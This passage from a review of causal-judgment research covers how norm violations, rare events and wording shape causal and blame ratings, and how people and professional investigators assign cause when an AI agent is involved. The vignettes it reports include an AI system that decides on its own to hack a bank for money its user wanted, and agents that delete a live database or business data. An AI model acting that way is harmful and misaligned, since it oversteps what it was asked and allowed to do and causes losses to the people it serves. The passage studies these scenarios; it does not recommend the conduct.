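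A broken rule outweighed this preference. In another version, company policy let Alice use the computer only in the mornings and Zoe only in the afternoons, so that someone was always free to answer the phone. Zoe logged in at 9:00 anyway, at the same time as Alice, and 74 of 92 participants named her as the sole cause. Even when Zoe logged in half an hour before Alice, 62.7 percent named only Zoe and 14.7 percent named only Alice.

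The severity of the outcome also changed the answers. When the double login deleted important customer emails and nobody had broken a rule, the share naming both women fell from 81.5 to 48.6 percent, and the share answering "none of the two" rose from 11.1 to 43.2 percent. Participants were apparently reluctant to connect blameless people with a bad result, although the deletion depended on both logins. An incident reviewer with the same reluctance might leave the vendor and the engineer out of a report because neither did anything wrong.

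An event's position has a different effect in other kinds of chain. Reuter and colleagues describe earlier research in which people picked the first event as the cause if it set off the rest, as with a row of dominoes. If the events were independent, people picked the last, as when three family members each feed a fish that can survive only one meal a day. Barbara Spellman proposed one explanation in 1997, that people choose the event that most raised the probability of the outcome.

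Human actions complicate this explanation. When an earlier event only creates an opportunity for a later one, people tend to name just the later one as the cause if the events are physical, but name both if they are human actions. In the data loss, the engineer's key made the agent's command possible, so whom people name may depend on whether they see the command as an action or as something closer to a physical event.

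People can also select a failure to act as a cause. Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021), in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, analysed the answers of 275 people who watched short animations. Two balls collided and one rolled towards a goal, while a paddle either blocked a tube in the ball's path or stayed still. Participants learned beforehand either that the balls should not collide or that the paddle should behave differently from how it did in the video. Each video stopped before the ball reached the goal, and participants chose what would cause it to get there. In the two videos where the paddle stayed still, the odds of choosing a factor were about 14 and 9 times as high when that factor violated the stated norm.

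In the video where the paddle moved, they were only 2.7 times as high, and participants tended to choose the paddle even when the collision was the violation. Henne and colleagues suspected that the paddle's movement had attracted attention because participants had rarely seen it move, and they added another video with a moving paddle to their next experiment.

Breaking a rule has less effect on causal judgments if the person did not know they were breaking the rule. Güver and Kneer (2025) report in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* that participants in work by Lara Kirfel and Jonathan Phillips judged people who unknowingly broke a rule to be no more causal than people who kept it. A reviewer could therefore name a different cause depending on whether the engineer had read the access policy, even though reading it would not change what the key could open.

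### Imagined alternatives, blame and wording

Researchers agree that broken rules affect these answers but disagree about why, and the reason matters to investigators. One explanation, which underlies the formal models, is that a breach makes it easier to imagine events going differently. Kominsky and colleagues draw on two older lines of work here. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that when something unlikely happens, people find it relevant to consider a more likely course of events. Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne found that after a morally bad act, people consider what would have happened without it. If investigators select causes in this way, their reasoning could be sound, because they would be comparing what happened with an alternative worth considering.

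Mark Alicke's culpable control model describes a bias in which people first want to blame someone who behaved badly, then exaggerate that person's causal role to justify the blame. An investigator who does this has decided whom to blame before examining the evidence.

Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann trace the problem to the wording of the question participants are asked. "Cause" can refer to what produced an outcome or to who should answer for it, and participants may choose the second meaning when a story involves wrongdoing. In that case, clearer wording would fix the problem. Justin Sytsma argues that responsibility is part of the word's ordinary meaning, so participants are using it correctly. If he is right, many readers will take a report that names someone as the cause to mean that this person is responsible, whatever its author intended.

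Samland and Waldmann based part of their case on a story about two gardeners, Alex and Benni, whose employer wants them to use only one fertiliser because combining two might harm the plants. Benni applies the other one, and the plants that both men look after dry up. Participants tended to single out Benni when asked which person was the cause, but his breach had no such effect when they were asked about the chemicals. Why Benni used the wrong fertiliser also mattered. In some versions he decides to use it, and in others he picks it up by mistake, never hears the instruction, or follows a lie that Alex has told him. These results are what one would expect if people were judging responsibility.

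In *Causation and norms of proper functioning*, Phillips and Kominsky (2017) replicated the gardener study with 610 participants, 439 of whom passed the comprehension checks. They also asked participants whether it was relevant to consider what each gardener or chemical could have done differently. The answers followed the same pattern as the causal judgments, including the difference between people and chemicals. So the explanation based on imagined alternatives fits the gardener study equally well. People may imagine Benni choosing differently without imagining a different chemical.

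To separate the two explanations, Phillips and Kominsky needed an object that violated a norm of its own. They invented a vending machine with several levers. A professor and an assistant each pull a different lever and get a pencil, which leaves none for a student who has to take a test. In one version, faculty are not allowed to take pencils. In another, the professor pulls a lever for an eraser, but the lever is faulty and also releases a broken pencil.

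When the professor broke the rule, participants favoured the professor over the assistant as the cause, but did not favour the professor's lever in the same way. When the lever malfunctioned, they favoured the lever and not the professor. The lever malfunctioned often, so they were not just reacting to a rare event. These answers are hard to read as judgments about moral responsibility, since nobody holds a lever accountable. But people do say that a worn part was "responsible" for a breakdown, so the experiment does not rule out that participants were judging responsibility in this looser sense.

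The most direct test of imagined alternatives changes what people imagine without changing the rules. Phillips and Kominsky had some participants describe how the person could have acted differently, and others how the object could have worked differently. In the fuller journal version, *Immoral Professors and Malfunctioning Tools* (2019), Kominsky and Phillips report that this affected causal judgments of people and of objects in similar ways. This is stronger evidence than the matching patterns in the gardener study, because in that study a wish to blame Benni could have influenced both sets of answers.

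Several results also count against blame as the whole explanation. The animations of Henne and colleagues contained no one to blame, and participants chose the cause of the outcome before it happened. In a follow-up, the effect did not depend on how much the objects seemed like agents. Kominsky and colleagues also found supersession for a good outcome. In their scenario, Suzy and Billy log in to a computer at the same time and unexpectedly delete emails containing viruses. Suzy's rating was 4.27 when Billy had permission and 2.90 when he did not. A wish to clear Suzy of blame can't explain this, because there was no harm to blame her for. Abnormal deflation, if it holds up, also counts against the blame account.

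One result in *Highlighting the Causal Meaning of Causal Test Questions* supports Samland and Waldmann's view. When participants learned how causes and effects went together over a series of trials instead of reading a story, the effect of norms disappeared, perhaps because the task made clear that the question was about the mechanism. Gill and colleagues mention another possibility, that people given quantitative information treat the task as a mathematical puzzle and stop relying on their usual intuitions. On either explanation, the form in which investigators receive evidence could affect which cause they name. A broken rule may influence them less when they read a table of logged failures than when they read a colleague's narrative of the same events.

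### Rules that have nothing to do with the harm

If blame distorts causal judgment, wrongdoing should raise a person's causal rating even when it made no difference to the harm. Alicke tried to show this in 1992 with a story about a driver who speeds home and collides with another car. Participants rated the driver as more of a cause if he was hurrying to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was hurrying to hide their anniversary present. Sytsma repeated the study and found that participants also thought the driver with the cocaine was worse at driving, which would be a legitimate reason to give him a higher rating.

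The office policy in the study by Reuter and colleagues comes closer to an irrelevant rule, because it was meant to keep someone free to answer the phone. But if Zoe had followed it, she would not have been logged in that morning and the computer would not have sent the email. Someone who imagined her following the rule would therefore correctly conclude that the outcome would have been different.

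Güver and Kneer removed that connection in five experiments with 2,688 participants. In a story based on a real criminal case, Mark is smoking at a music festival when Lauren, who runs the stage effects, launches coloured powder over the crowd. Neither knows that the powder can burn. It touches Mark's cigarette, ignites and injures several people. One version mentions no rule, and another forbids smoking. In a third, the festival bans toplessness and Mark comes in his underwear. In the last, everyone is supposed to wear a green cap for a world-record attempt, and Mark chooses not to wear one. A shirt or a cap would not have prevented the fire.

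Some participants read a single version. Others read the version without a rule alongside a version with one, and rated Mark's counterpart in each. Güver and Kneer then repeated both designs with a story in which sparks from a construction site set fire to rubbish bags that Mark has left outside his building. The table shows the effect of each breach on Mark's causal rating as Cohen's d, the difference between the average ratings divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

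| Story | Rule that Mark breaks | Each participant read one version | Each participant compared two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festival | No smoking | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| Festival | No toplessness | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Festival | Wear a green cap | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Rubbish bags | Leave nothing near the entrance | 1.85 | 0.79 |
| Rubbish bags | Use blue bags, not grey | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| Rubbish bags | Tie bags with a sailor's knot | 0.89 | 0.13 |

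Using a grey bag instead of an otherwise identical blue one had an effect that researchers would normally call large. When participants could see that the colour was the only difference, 74 percent gave both men the same causal rating, and more than 80 percent did so for the cap. So most people do not think such rules should matter, but the rules affect their ratings when they see only one version. This is good evidence of bias because the ratings are compared with the participants' own standards rather than a philosopher's.

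The comparison has a weakness, because showing people two nearly identical stories may suggest that they ought to answer consistently, and the version without a rule always came first. However, most participants who compared the versions with and without a relevant rule still rated the two men differently, so they were not just repeating their first answer. About half or somewhat more of the effect of the smoking ban and the entrance rule remained after comparison. That remainder may reflect sound reasoning, since obeying either rule would have prevented the fire.

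Güver and Kneer gave the story about the bags to another 960 people to test whether participants thought that someone who ignores a dress code is generally careless and should have foreseen an accident. Half of the new group judged how foreseeable injuries were before they learned about the fire. For this half, breaking the blue-bag or knot rule made no difference to foreseeability (d of 0.03 and 0.06), but still raised Mark's causal rating afterwards (0.71 and 0.77). People who already knew about the fire rated the injuries as more foreseeable overall, and slightly more so if Mark had broken one of the pointless rules. A final experiment, about an accident at a shooting range, produced the same pattern.

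That result should worry investigators, who always know the outcome. An investigator might justify naming the engineer by saying that the engineer should have foreseen the loss, even though that impression comes from hindsight and an unrelated breach.

Güver and Kneer conclude that breaking an irrelevant rule raises causal ratings by increasing blame. In the festival and rubbish-bag stories, participants blamed Mark more when he had broken a pointless rule, and the extra blame statistically accounted for the whole rise in his causal rating. But the same people answered both questions, so the analysis cannot show that blame came first. Samland and Waldmann could reply that participants were using "cause" to mean "accountable". Even then, people held Mark more accountable because of a cap that had nothing to do with the fire, so clearer wording would not remove the whole problem.

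Suppose the engineer in the data loss had also skipped a compulsory course on expense claims. Mentioning this in the postmortem would be accurate, but it would probably lead readers to see the engineer as more of a cause of the loss. A thorough investigation is likely to find several such breaches, especially by the people it examines most closely.

### What holds up, and what short stories leave out

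Inflation and supersession have replicated well. Gill and colleagues found both in two large samples, and Güver and Kneer found inflation for relevant rules in all three of their stories. Researchers disagree about how much of the effects remains after accounting for what participants infer about the person's state of mind. Sytsma found that very little remained after telling participants explicitly what the person knew and wanted. Güver and Kneer found large effects of relevant rules that participants' ratings of the person's knowledge, desires and foresight could not fully explain.

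As the table shows, effect sizes vary too much from story to story for anyone to use them to predict how far a particular breach would sway a particular reviewer. Many of the studies also excluded a large share of their participants for failing attention and comprehension checks. Güver and Kneer excluded 36 percent of those who read a single version of the festival story, and Gill and colleagues excluded 2,060 people to reach their sample of 3,000. Phillips and Kominsky report that their key results remain when they relax the exclusions.

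Almost all the participants were members of the public, recruited online, who read a few paragraphs and answered straight away. Investigators have weeks, colleagues to argue with, and training. Reuter and colleagues found no difference between participants with some training in philosophy and those without, but philosophy courses do not teach people how to investigate accidents. Practice may matter more. In a study of judgments about whether people had acted intentionally, which Gill and colleagues cite, norms influenced participants' judgments much less for the last of a series of stories than for the first. An investigator who has read hundreds of incident files might also be less influenced by norms, although that study did not test judgments about causes.

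The stories also supply facts that an investigator would have to discover. Readers of the pen story know who took the last two pens, and readers of the festival story know that the powder was combustible. Participants did not have to decide whose account to trust or when to stop looking. A broken rule might also affect which logs an investigator opens first, and a study that gives participants all the facts cannot detect this.

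## Experiments in which an AI is one of the contributors

The contributors in those stories were people or simple objects such as levers and chemicals. An AI agent does not fit easily into either group. Like a person, it can choose an action that nobody ordered, but a company built it, somebody gave it the task, and no court can hold it liable. Experiments with an AI contributor have produced seemingly contradictory results. In some experiments, people treat the AI as the main cause, while in others they name the nearest human.

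The most detailed evidence comes from Carro and Lagnado, who recruited nearly 700 people in the UK and the US for five experiments on a single fictional crime.

### Ten versions of a bank hack

In one experiment's scenario, Henry Brown, an ordinary user of a popular AI system, asks it to "generate money quickly". The AI considers several options, decides on its own to hack a bank, and causes losses of millions of dollars. Fifty participants rated how much Brown and the AI had each caused the outcome, using separate scales from 0 to 100 so that both could score highly. The AI averaged 80.4 and Brown 42.2. Blame ratings differed almost as much, averaging 78.4 for the AI and 45 for Brown.

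Several explanations fit this result: the AI acted last, it broke the law while Brown only made an innocent request, and it apparently knew what it was doing. When participants explained their ratings, 26 percent of the answers referred to intention or foresight, 20 percent to autonomy and 18 percent to broken norms. Carro and Lagnado then varied the story to see which differences mattered. The table shows the average causality ratings.

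| Version of the story | Human | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 42.2 | 80.4 | – |
| The same, but the human wants to fund a political campaign | 50.9 | 79.5 | – |
| Human orders the hack, AI carries it out | 82.0 | 62.2 | – |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 48.1 | 78.2 | – |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 92.7 | 27.4 | – |
| AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 84.4 | 56.3 | – |
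| Human asks for money, AI chooses to hack, developer skimped on security tests | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| Human orders the hack, developer ignored test results | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| Human asks for money, AI has two named parts | 25.0 | 68.7 (language model), 78.4 (acting tool) | – |
| Human orders the hack, AI has two named parts | 88.7 | 51.8 (language model), 56.7 (acting tool) | – |

The ranking reverses when Brown orders the AI to hack the bank, with Brown scoring 20 points higher than the AI. The AI still acts last and still breaks the law, so neither fact is enough to make it the main cause. Brown's conduct is now wrongful too, which might explain a tie but not the gap. The but-for test doesn't explain the gap either, because participants thought the losses would have been about as likely without Brown (24 out of 100) as without the AI (22).

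Giving the AI still more freedom barely changed the ratings. In one version, Brown gives no instruction and only tells the AI about his political ambitions. The AI infers that money would increase its own influence and hacks the bank to get it. The ratings are close to those for the version in which Brown asks for money. They seem to depend mostly on whether the AI chooses the harmful means, and change little when it also chooses the goal.

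These ratings suggest that reviewers of the data loss would see the agent as more of a cause than the person who assigned the clean-up job. They would probably reverse that order if the person had typed in the name of the live database. But the AI in the story meant to hack the bank. Since so many participants mentioned intention, the agent might get a lower rating for causing the data loss by mistake.

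Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. The human always scored higher than the AI in the same role, by 13 to 26 points. For example, a human who chose to hack after a vague request scored 92.7, while an AI that did so scored 79.5. If reviewers judge the same way, they will see an engineer who deletes a live database at an agent's suggestion as more of a cause than an agent that does so at an engineer's suggestion.

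Rating the person higher is not necessarily a bias. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less able to depart from its instructions, so a person who carries out an order has made a choice that the AI has not. That would be a good reason for the higher rating if the AI involved were less able to depart from its instructions, but a poor one if it could decline a request. The comparison also has weaknesses. Separate groups of participants rated the original and swapped roles, and in the swapped story the AI wants money for its own political campaign, which some readers may have found hard to take seriously.

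### Adding a developer and naming the parts

Reviews of real incidents usually involve more parties than one user and one AI. In their fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the company that developed the system. The paper's results paragraph for this experiment repeats the paragraph for the fifth experiment, so the tables are a better source for the results.

In one version, the developer fails to run adequate security tests before releasing the AI. Brown asks for money and goes grocery shopping while the AI works, although the developer expects users to supervise it. The developer, though furthest from the harm, scored 81.8, slightly above the AI and more than twice as high as Brown.

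Carro and Lagnado conclude that the developer's presence lowered the user's rating and left the AI's unaffected. Compared with the earlier experiment without a developer, Brown's rating fell by 12.8 points and the AI's by 6.2. Only Brown's drop was statistically significant, and only narrowly (p = 0.04). A direct test found no reliable difference between the two drops. The earlier version also mentioned Brown's campaign, while the developer version left it out. In the original story, which also left out the campaign, Brown scored 42.2, only about 4 points higher than with the developer.

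On the other hand, the new story made Brown look careless, which should have raised Brown's rating, so the developer may have had a larger effect than the one measured. The direction of the effect matches the causal supersession found in stories about people. When Brown ordered the hack, the developer's breach did not lower Brown's rating. This fits Gill and colleagues' finding that supersession shrinks when both people have broken a rule.

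One result fits the formal models poorly. Once participants knew about the reckless developer, they thought the losses fairly likely even without the malicious Brown (59 out of 100, compared with 24 before), perhaps because they assumed that somebody else would have misused such a system. In the formula of Icard and colleagues, a wrongful act's score depends mostly on whether the act was necessary, so Brown's rating should have dropped sharply, but it stayed above 80.

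The fifth experiment is the most troubling for incident reviews. Participants read that the AI consisted of a language model, which interprets instructions and makes a plan, and an "agentic tool", which carries out the plan. Brown made the same request as before, but Brown's causality rating was 25.0 instead of 50.9. Participants again rated each contributor on a separate scale, so they did not have to divide a fixed number of points among more contributors.

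The AI's rating changed much less than Brown's, which fell by 26 points. The two parts of the divided AI averaged 73.5, about 6 points lower than the undivided AI. The paper gives this average as 68.7, but that figure is for the language model alone.

Part of the drop in Brown's rating may again be due to the missing campaign. Compared with the original story, the drop is 17 points, which is still large. Besides listing the components, the new version has the language model direct the tool to hack the accounts, which places another decision between Brown's request and the harm. When Brown had ordered the hack, naming the components did not significantly change Brown's rating or the AI's. The effect may therefore be limited to people whose own contribution looks innocent.

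Reports on multi-agent systems routinely name parts such as a planning agent, several sub-agents and the software that connects them to outside services. Each additional part named may make the person who set the task look like less of a cause, even though that person's actions are the same. Such a report would fail the test that irrelevant changes in how an incident is described should not change the named cause. A writer could try to compensate by describing the human side in equal detail, including who approved the task and who granted the access. Carro and Lagnado did not test whether dividing a company into its managers and engineers would lower the AI's rating in the same way.

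Participants also rated the tool that carried out the hack slightly higher than the language model that planned it (78.4 against 68.7). This resembles the preference for late events in stories about people. Reviewers of a multi-agent failure might therefore name the sub-agent that issued the final command as the cause, even if the planning agent had told it to, and retrain the sub-agent while leaving the faulty planner in place.

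All five experiments use variations of the same crime, so they cannot show how much the results depend on that crime. Other researchers have studied car crashes, therapy and office work, and some found the opposite ranking.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people about cars with two drivers. One drives while the other watches and can take over, and either can be a human or a machine. In each story, the car hits and kills a pedestrian. In some, only the second driver makes a mistake, by taking over and swerving into the pedestrian. Participants gave that driver similarly high blame ratings whether it was a human or a machine.

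In other stories, the main driver heads towards the pedestrian and the second driver fails to step in, so both make a mistake. When a human and a machine shared the car, the human's rating was 17 points higher than the machine's in one experiment and 13 points higher in another. For the same behaviour, a machine driver scored 57.2 when a human supervised it and 68.0 when another machine did. The human's presence apparently reduced the machine's rating. But the machine's score combines ratings of the car and its manufacturer, so it's unclear which of them benefited.

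*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) studied crashes with a single driver and found that participants rated machine drivers higher than human drivers on both causality and blame. Each participant read only about human drivers or only about machines. The gap was small, but it appeared in two experiments with 515 participants in total. Participants also thought machines were more likely to make mistakes in these situations. If people simply treated the less expected failure as more of a cause, they should have rated the human drivers higher.

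The two studies are compatible because they tested different situations. Franklin and colleagues compared a machine acting alone with a human acting alone. Awad and colleagues found their difference only when a machine and a human in the same car had both made mistakes. An incident review usually resembles the shared car, since there is almost always a person who could have stepped in. However, the shared-car result did not hold in a third experiment, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

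Domain cannot be the main explanation, because both studies concern car crashes. Carro and Lagnado cite Mei and colleagues (2025), who also found more blame for automated vehicles than for humans. They also cite Brailsford and colleagues (2025), who studied everyday collaboration with AI and found that participants tended to hold the AI more responsible.

A study set in banking found the same apparent conflict. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) told participants that a two-member team processing loans had made a serious error, such as discriminating against applicants, but not which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two with a slider. Across four experiments, they assigned between 7 and 14 points more responsibility to a human paired with an AI than to a human paired with another human.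 The effect appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the human, although people usually try to avoid blame.

Autonomy helps explain why this result differs from that of the bank hack. Participants knew that the AI had chosen the crime in the hacking story, but in the loan story they did not know who had chosen what, and they assumed that the human had more freedom to act. In the one experiment that tested this explanation, that assumption statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the human's share rose. Participants rated both autonomy and responsibility after reading about the error, so the analysis cannot establish that one led to the other. But it suggests that reviewers may assume a person was in control if the logs do not show how an agent reached a decision.

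The interpretation also depends on which comparison is used. In the first loan experiment, participants who imagined being paired with an AI assigned themselves 47.8 out of 100 points of responsibility, leaving slightly more than half for the AI. Those paired with a human colleague assigned themselves less, 40.8 points. The same answers could therefore be reported as people blaming the AI or as people blaming themselves more when they work with an AI.

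Sliders also force a trade-off, so a participant who thinks both members of a team were fully responsible cannot say so. Rating each contributor separately avoids this. In Carro and Lagnado's version with a malicious user and a reckless developer, the three causality ratings add up to 218. Some trade-off may still be genuine. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, found that blaming one contributor more reduced the blame for the other, whether each was a human or a machine. They also found that people blamed whoever had violated a norm, and that this effect was equally strong for humans and machines.

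The wording of the question affects how high the AI is rated more than it affects how the contributors are ranked. Awad and colleagues found no reliable difference between answers about blame and answers about causal responsibility, and combined them. But in the bank hack, an AI that obeyed an order scored 62 for causality and 47 for blame, while the user who gave the order scored slightly higher for blame than for causality. People seem more willing to call an obedient AI a cause than to blame it. Asking "who is to blame?" may therefore lead a review to focus more on humans than asking "what caused this?"

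In some studies, people judge humans and machines to be about equally causal and blameworthy. Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, asked 298 people about a patient who harmed herself a few hours after a session with either an AI therapist or a human one. Participants rated the two therapists alike on causality and blame, even though they thought the human was better able to foresee the outcome when the session was unsympathetic. In unsympathetic sessions, they also rated the human therapist as more causal than the person who had trained the helpline's staff. But their causal ratings of the AI and its developer did not differ reliably at any level of sympathy. A report that named only the human therapist would match how these participants saw the case, but one that named only the AI would leave out the developer, whom they considered about equally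 causal.

Carro and Lagnado report that Stuart and Kneer (2021) found less blame for a robot than for a human or a corporation that made the same decision on a farm. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), apparently referring to the same experiment, describes blame for the three as relatively similar. Because these accounts conflict, the experiment is weak support for a general tendency to blame machines less.

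Together, these experiments suggest that reviewers tend to select the AI as the cause when they know that the AI itself chose the harmful act, and the human when the human ordered the act, also made a mistake, or might have been in control. No experiment has varied all of these conditions, so this pattern comes from comparing studies that also differ in other ways.

### The moral crumple zone

In a well-known paper, *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. This predicts that people will usually blame the human more than the AI. Elish compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver, because the operator takes blame that would otherwise damage the technology's reputation.

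One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water to the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the accident began. Press coverage nevertheless concentrated on human error. Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accident, but criticizes the account as incomplete because it left out the designers, managers and regulators.

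*Moral Crumple Zones* relies on accident histories and news coverage. These can show that operators took the blame, but not whether they would have taken less if another person had done the machine's job. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) also argues from past disasters, and extends the idea to current AI systems. It claims that keeping a "human in the loop" shifts liability to users and contractors while providers disclaim harm.

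Several experiments support parts of the claim. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people blame drivers for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. It explains that people who supervise automation for long periods lose track of the road and may not have time to recover when the system suddenly fails. This study comes closest to Elish's idea, because the drivers have a duty to intervene but little ability to do so. The experiments by Awad and colleagues on cars with shared control provide partial support, since the machine's rating fell when a human had also failed to act, but not when the machine made the only mistake. The loan experiments support the claim when nobody knows who did what.

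Carro and Lagnado's results mostly go against Elish's crumple zone idea. Brown is the human nearest to the AI and has little control over how it makes money, which should make Brown an ideal crumple zone, yet the AI scores much higher. When a developer is added to the story, the distant company scores highest and Brown's rating falls. The role swap gives Elish some support, because people rated a human higher than an AI in the same role. But in three of the four comparisons, the human really did order or carry out the crime. In the fourth, the human only asked for money, yet scored higher than an AI that did the same (50.9 against 27.4).

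Sometimes people blame the AI instead. Qiao and colleagues cite research by Hohenstein and Jung (2020) on people who used chatbots to help them communicate online. When a conversation went badly, people could blame the chatbot and continue to trust each other. *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents* likewise reports that people blamed human advisers less than AI ones. A company could exploit this by describing a loss as the agent's error when the company's own access rules had allowed the loss.

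Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign fault when the AI can no longer bear any. Each of their 199 mock jurors considered two of four stories. In one, which resembles the data loss, an AI system deletes business data from a shared server. The victim, who managed the server, had ignored two emails recommending backups and labels. Jurors divided 100 percent of the legal fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the AI's user and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the 100 percent again among the other three.

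Only 36 percent of the jurors assigned the AI any fault in either of their stories, whereas causality ratings in the bank hack were 60 to 80. The jurors had training in legal fault, including whether someone had taken reasonable care, and many may have thought that a machine could cause harm without being at fault.

Three jurors initially agreed on how to divide fault for a leaked manuscript, giving the victim 10 percent, the deploying company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. They then reassigned the AI's share in different ways. One moved all 15 percent to the company. Another increased the other three shares roughly in proportion, to 12 percent for the victim, 47 for the company and 41 for the user. The third raised the victim's share to 25 percent and the user's to 45, and lowered the company's from 40 to 30.

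How often fault went to the wrong party depends on who should take on the AI's share. If the company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee, some of the fault was misplaced in 73 percent of the answers that had blamed the AI. If everyone else's share should grow in proportion, the figure is 27 percent. American courts usually take the proportional approach when a defendant cannot pay. Some of the 27 percent may be ordinary inconsistency, since every juror had to remove the AI and there was no comparison group that simply answered again.

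A company could create the same situation with an incident form that has fields for the responsible employee and vendor but none for the agent. A reviewer who thought the agent was largely at fault would have to assign its share of the blame to someone else. In the mock trials, participants sometimes assigned it to the person who had suffered the loss.

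## Studies of professional accident investigators

Professional investigators might choose causes more carefully than the members of the public in most earlier experiments, because they are trained and can gather more evidence. The research on them comes from aviation, industry, nuclear power and health care. Most of it tests whether their conclusions depend on things that should matter little, such as a worker's reputation or how much harm an accident happened to cause, and does not directly test the effect of broken rules or rare events.

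### A bad record in the file

Investigators often know something about a case before they start. MacLean (2010), in *Investigating Industrial Investigators*, surveyed 169 industrial investigators across Canada. Of the 153 who answered a question about prior knowledge, 70 percent usually knew the people involved and 76 percent knew the equipment. Most saw this as an advantage, and 86 percent of the full sample thought the best investigator has at least some knowledge of the people, equipment or job. Investigators made 171 positive comments about prior knowledge and 93 negative ones, but their comments about its effect on their final decisions were mostly negative, by 39 to 12.

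MacLean then ran an experiment with 39 professional investigators. Each read two safety reports, one on a worker who handled tyres and one on a tyre. Depending on the version, either the worker or the tyre had a poor record. As a warm-up, participants explained how the one with the poor record could have caused an accident. They then read a summary of the accident they were to investigate and divided 100 percent of the cause among the worker, the tyre and other factors. Finally, they received two more pieces of evidence, one pointing to the worker and one to the tyre, and divided the cause again. MacLean designed the evidence to implicate the two equally.

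Some participants also took a short lesson on tunnel vision. The table shows the average answers of the 23 who did not.

| Poor safety record | Stage | Worker | Tyre | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | First answer | 69 | 16 | 15 |
| Tyre | First answer | 26 | 51 | 23 |
| Worker | After more evidence | 61 | 20 | 19 |
| Tyre | After more evidence | 45 | 36 | 18 |

Participants at first rated the worker's share of the cause 42 points higher when they had read that the worker had a poor record. After they saw more evidence, the gap was 16 points, which could easily be chance in groups of 12 and 11 people. The extra evidence therefore seems to have weakened the effect of the background information. But it also moved the group that had read about the bad tyre towards blaming the worker, even though it was balanced. MacLean attributes this shift to the fundamental attribution error,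 a tendency to explain events by people's characters rather than their circumstances.

A poor safety record has some relevance. If the evidence cannot settle whether the worker or the tyre failed, it is reasonable to suspect the one that has failed before. The warm-up also influenced participants more than a line in a file would, because they had to write out a case against the worker or the tyre. Their belief that the record had influenced them only "slightly" to "somewhat", and that it had helped, is harder to defend.

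Investigators in the same experiment disagreed widely about a single file. Among those who read about the bad tyre, the tyre's share averaged 51 percent at first, with a standard deviation of 29 points, so answers as far apart as 22 and 80 percent were not unusual. The spread was just as wide after the extra evidence. Yet these investigators rated their confidence in their answers at 70 out of 100 or slightly higher. An organisation that had asked only one of them would have received a confident answer, without learning that a colleague might have given a very different one.

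The effect of a bad record probably carries over to AI incidents, since it depends on reviewers' prior beliefs and not on the type of evidence. Engineers who review their own company's agents will often have heard that a particular model mishandles files. In the data loss, that reputation could lead them to attribute more of the cause to the agent before they have opened the log.

### Whether experience helps

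Professionals did better than students in some respects. In MacLean's experiments, they suggested an average of 2.9 possible causes, compared with 1.9 for students. They also assigned 23 percent of the cause to factors other than the worker and the tyre, compared with 9 percent for students.

However, *Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators* (MacLean and Dror, 2023) found that professionals had a stronger tendency than students to blame the worker. MacLean and Dror gave both groups a summary that implicated a worker and a tyre equally, then combined the results with those of two earlier studies that used the same summary. The preference for blaming the worker was 0.97 standard deviations among professionals and 0.32 among students. The professionals were confident in their conclusions and believed they had been objective. These results are compatible with MacLean's,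 because an investigator can assign more of the cause to the working environment and still blame the worker more than the equipment for the rest.

Experience could strengthen this preference if investigators have seen many cases closed as human error and expect the next one to be the same. That expectation is useful if the earlier conclusions were right, but relying on it repeats earlier investigators' mistakes if they had the same preference. Checking facts more carefully may not be enough to correct it. In *Investigating Workplace Investigators*, MacLean and Schael had professionals separate facts from opinions before judging a witness statement, but this did not change the professionals' causal judgments.

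In pilot tests for the tyre experiment, professionals named supervision, management and training as causes, as many safety experts would want. Several also objected that they had too little information to propose any cause. MacLean was studying only direct causes, so she added slides telling participants to leave out those three factors. The main experiment therefore shows how investigators choose between a person and a piece of equipment when told to ignore the organisation, and it is not evidence that professionals overlook management.

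It is unclear how this preference would apply if one of the contributors were an AI agent. If reviewers think of the agent as equipment, they might select the engineer as the cause, just as these investigators favoured the worker over the tyre. They might instead select the agent if they think of it as more like a colleague. The bank-hack experiments suggest that people see an agent as the main cause when it chose the harmful act itself, but the participants were not investigators.

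### Deciding what to look at

Woodcock, Drury and colleagues (2005), in *Using simulated investigations for accident investigation studies*, criticise earlier research on bias for not letting participants decide which evidence to collect, and developed simulated investigations to study that choice. Drury, Woodcock and colleagues (2001), in *A New Model of How People Investigate Incidents*, used the method with 37 aviation maintenance staff who had investigated incidents before. Participants received a brief description of an incident based on a real one and had to question the experimenter to find out how it had happened, so they could not name a cause they never asked about. The researchers recorded which questions participants asked and in what order.

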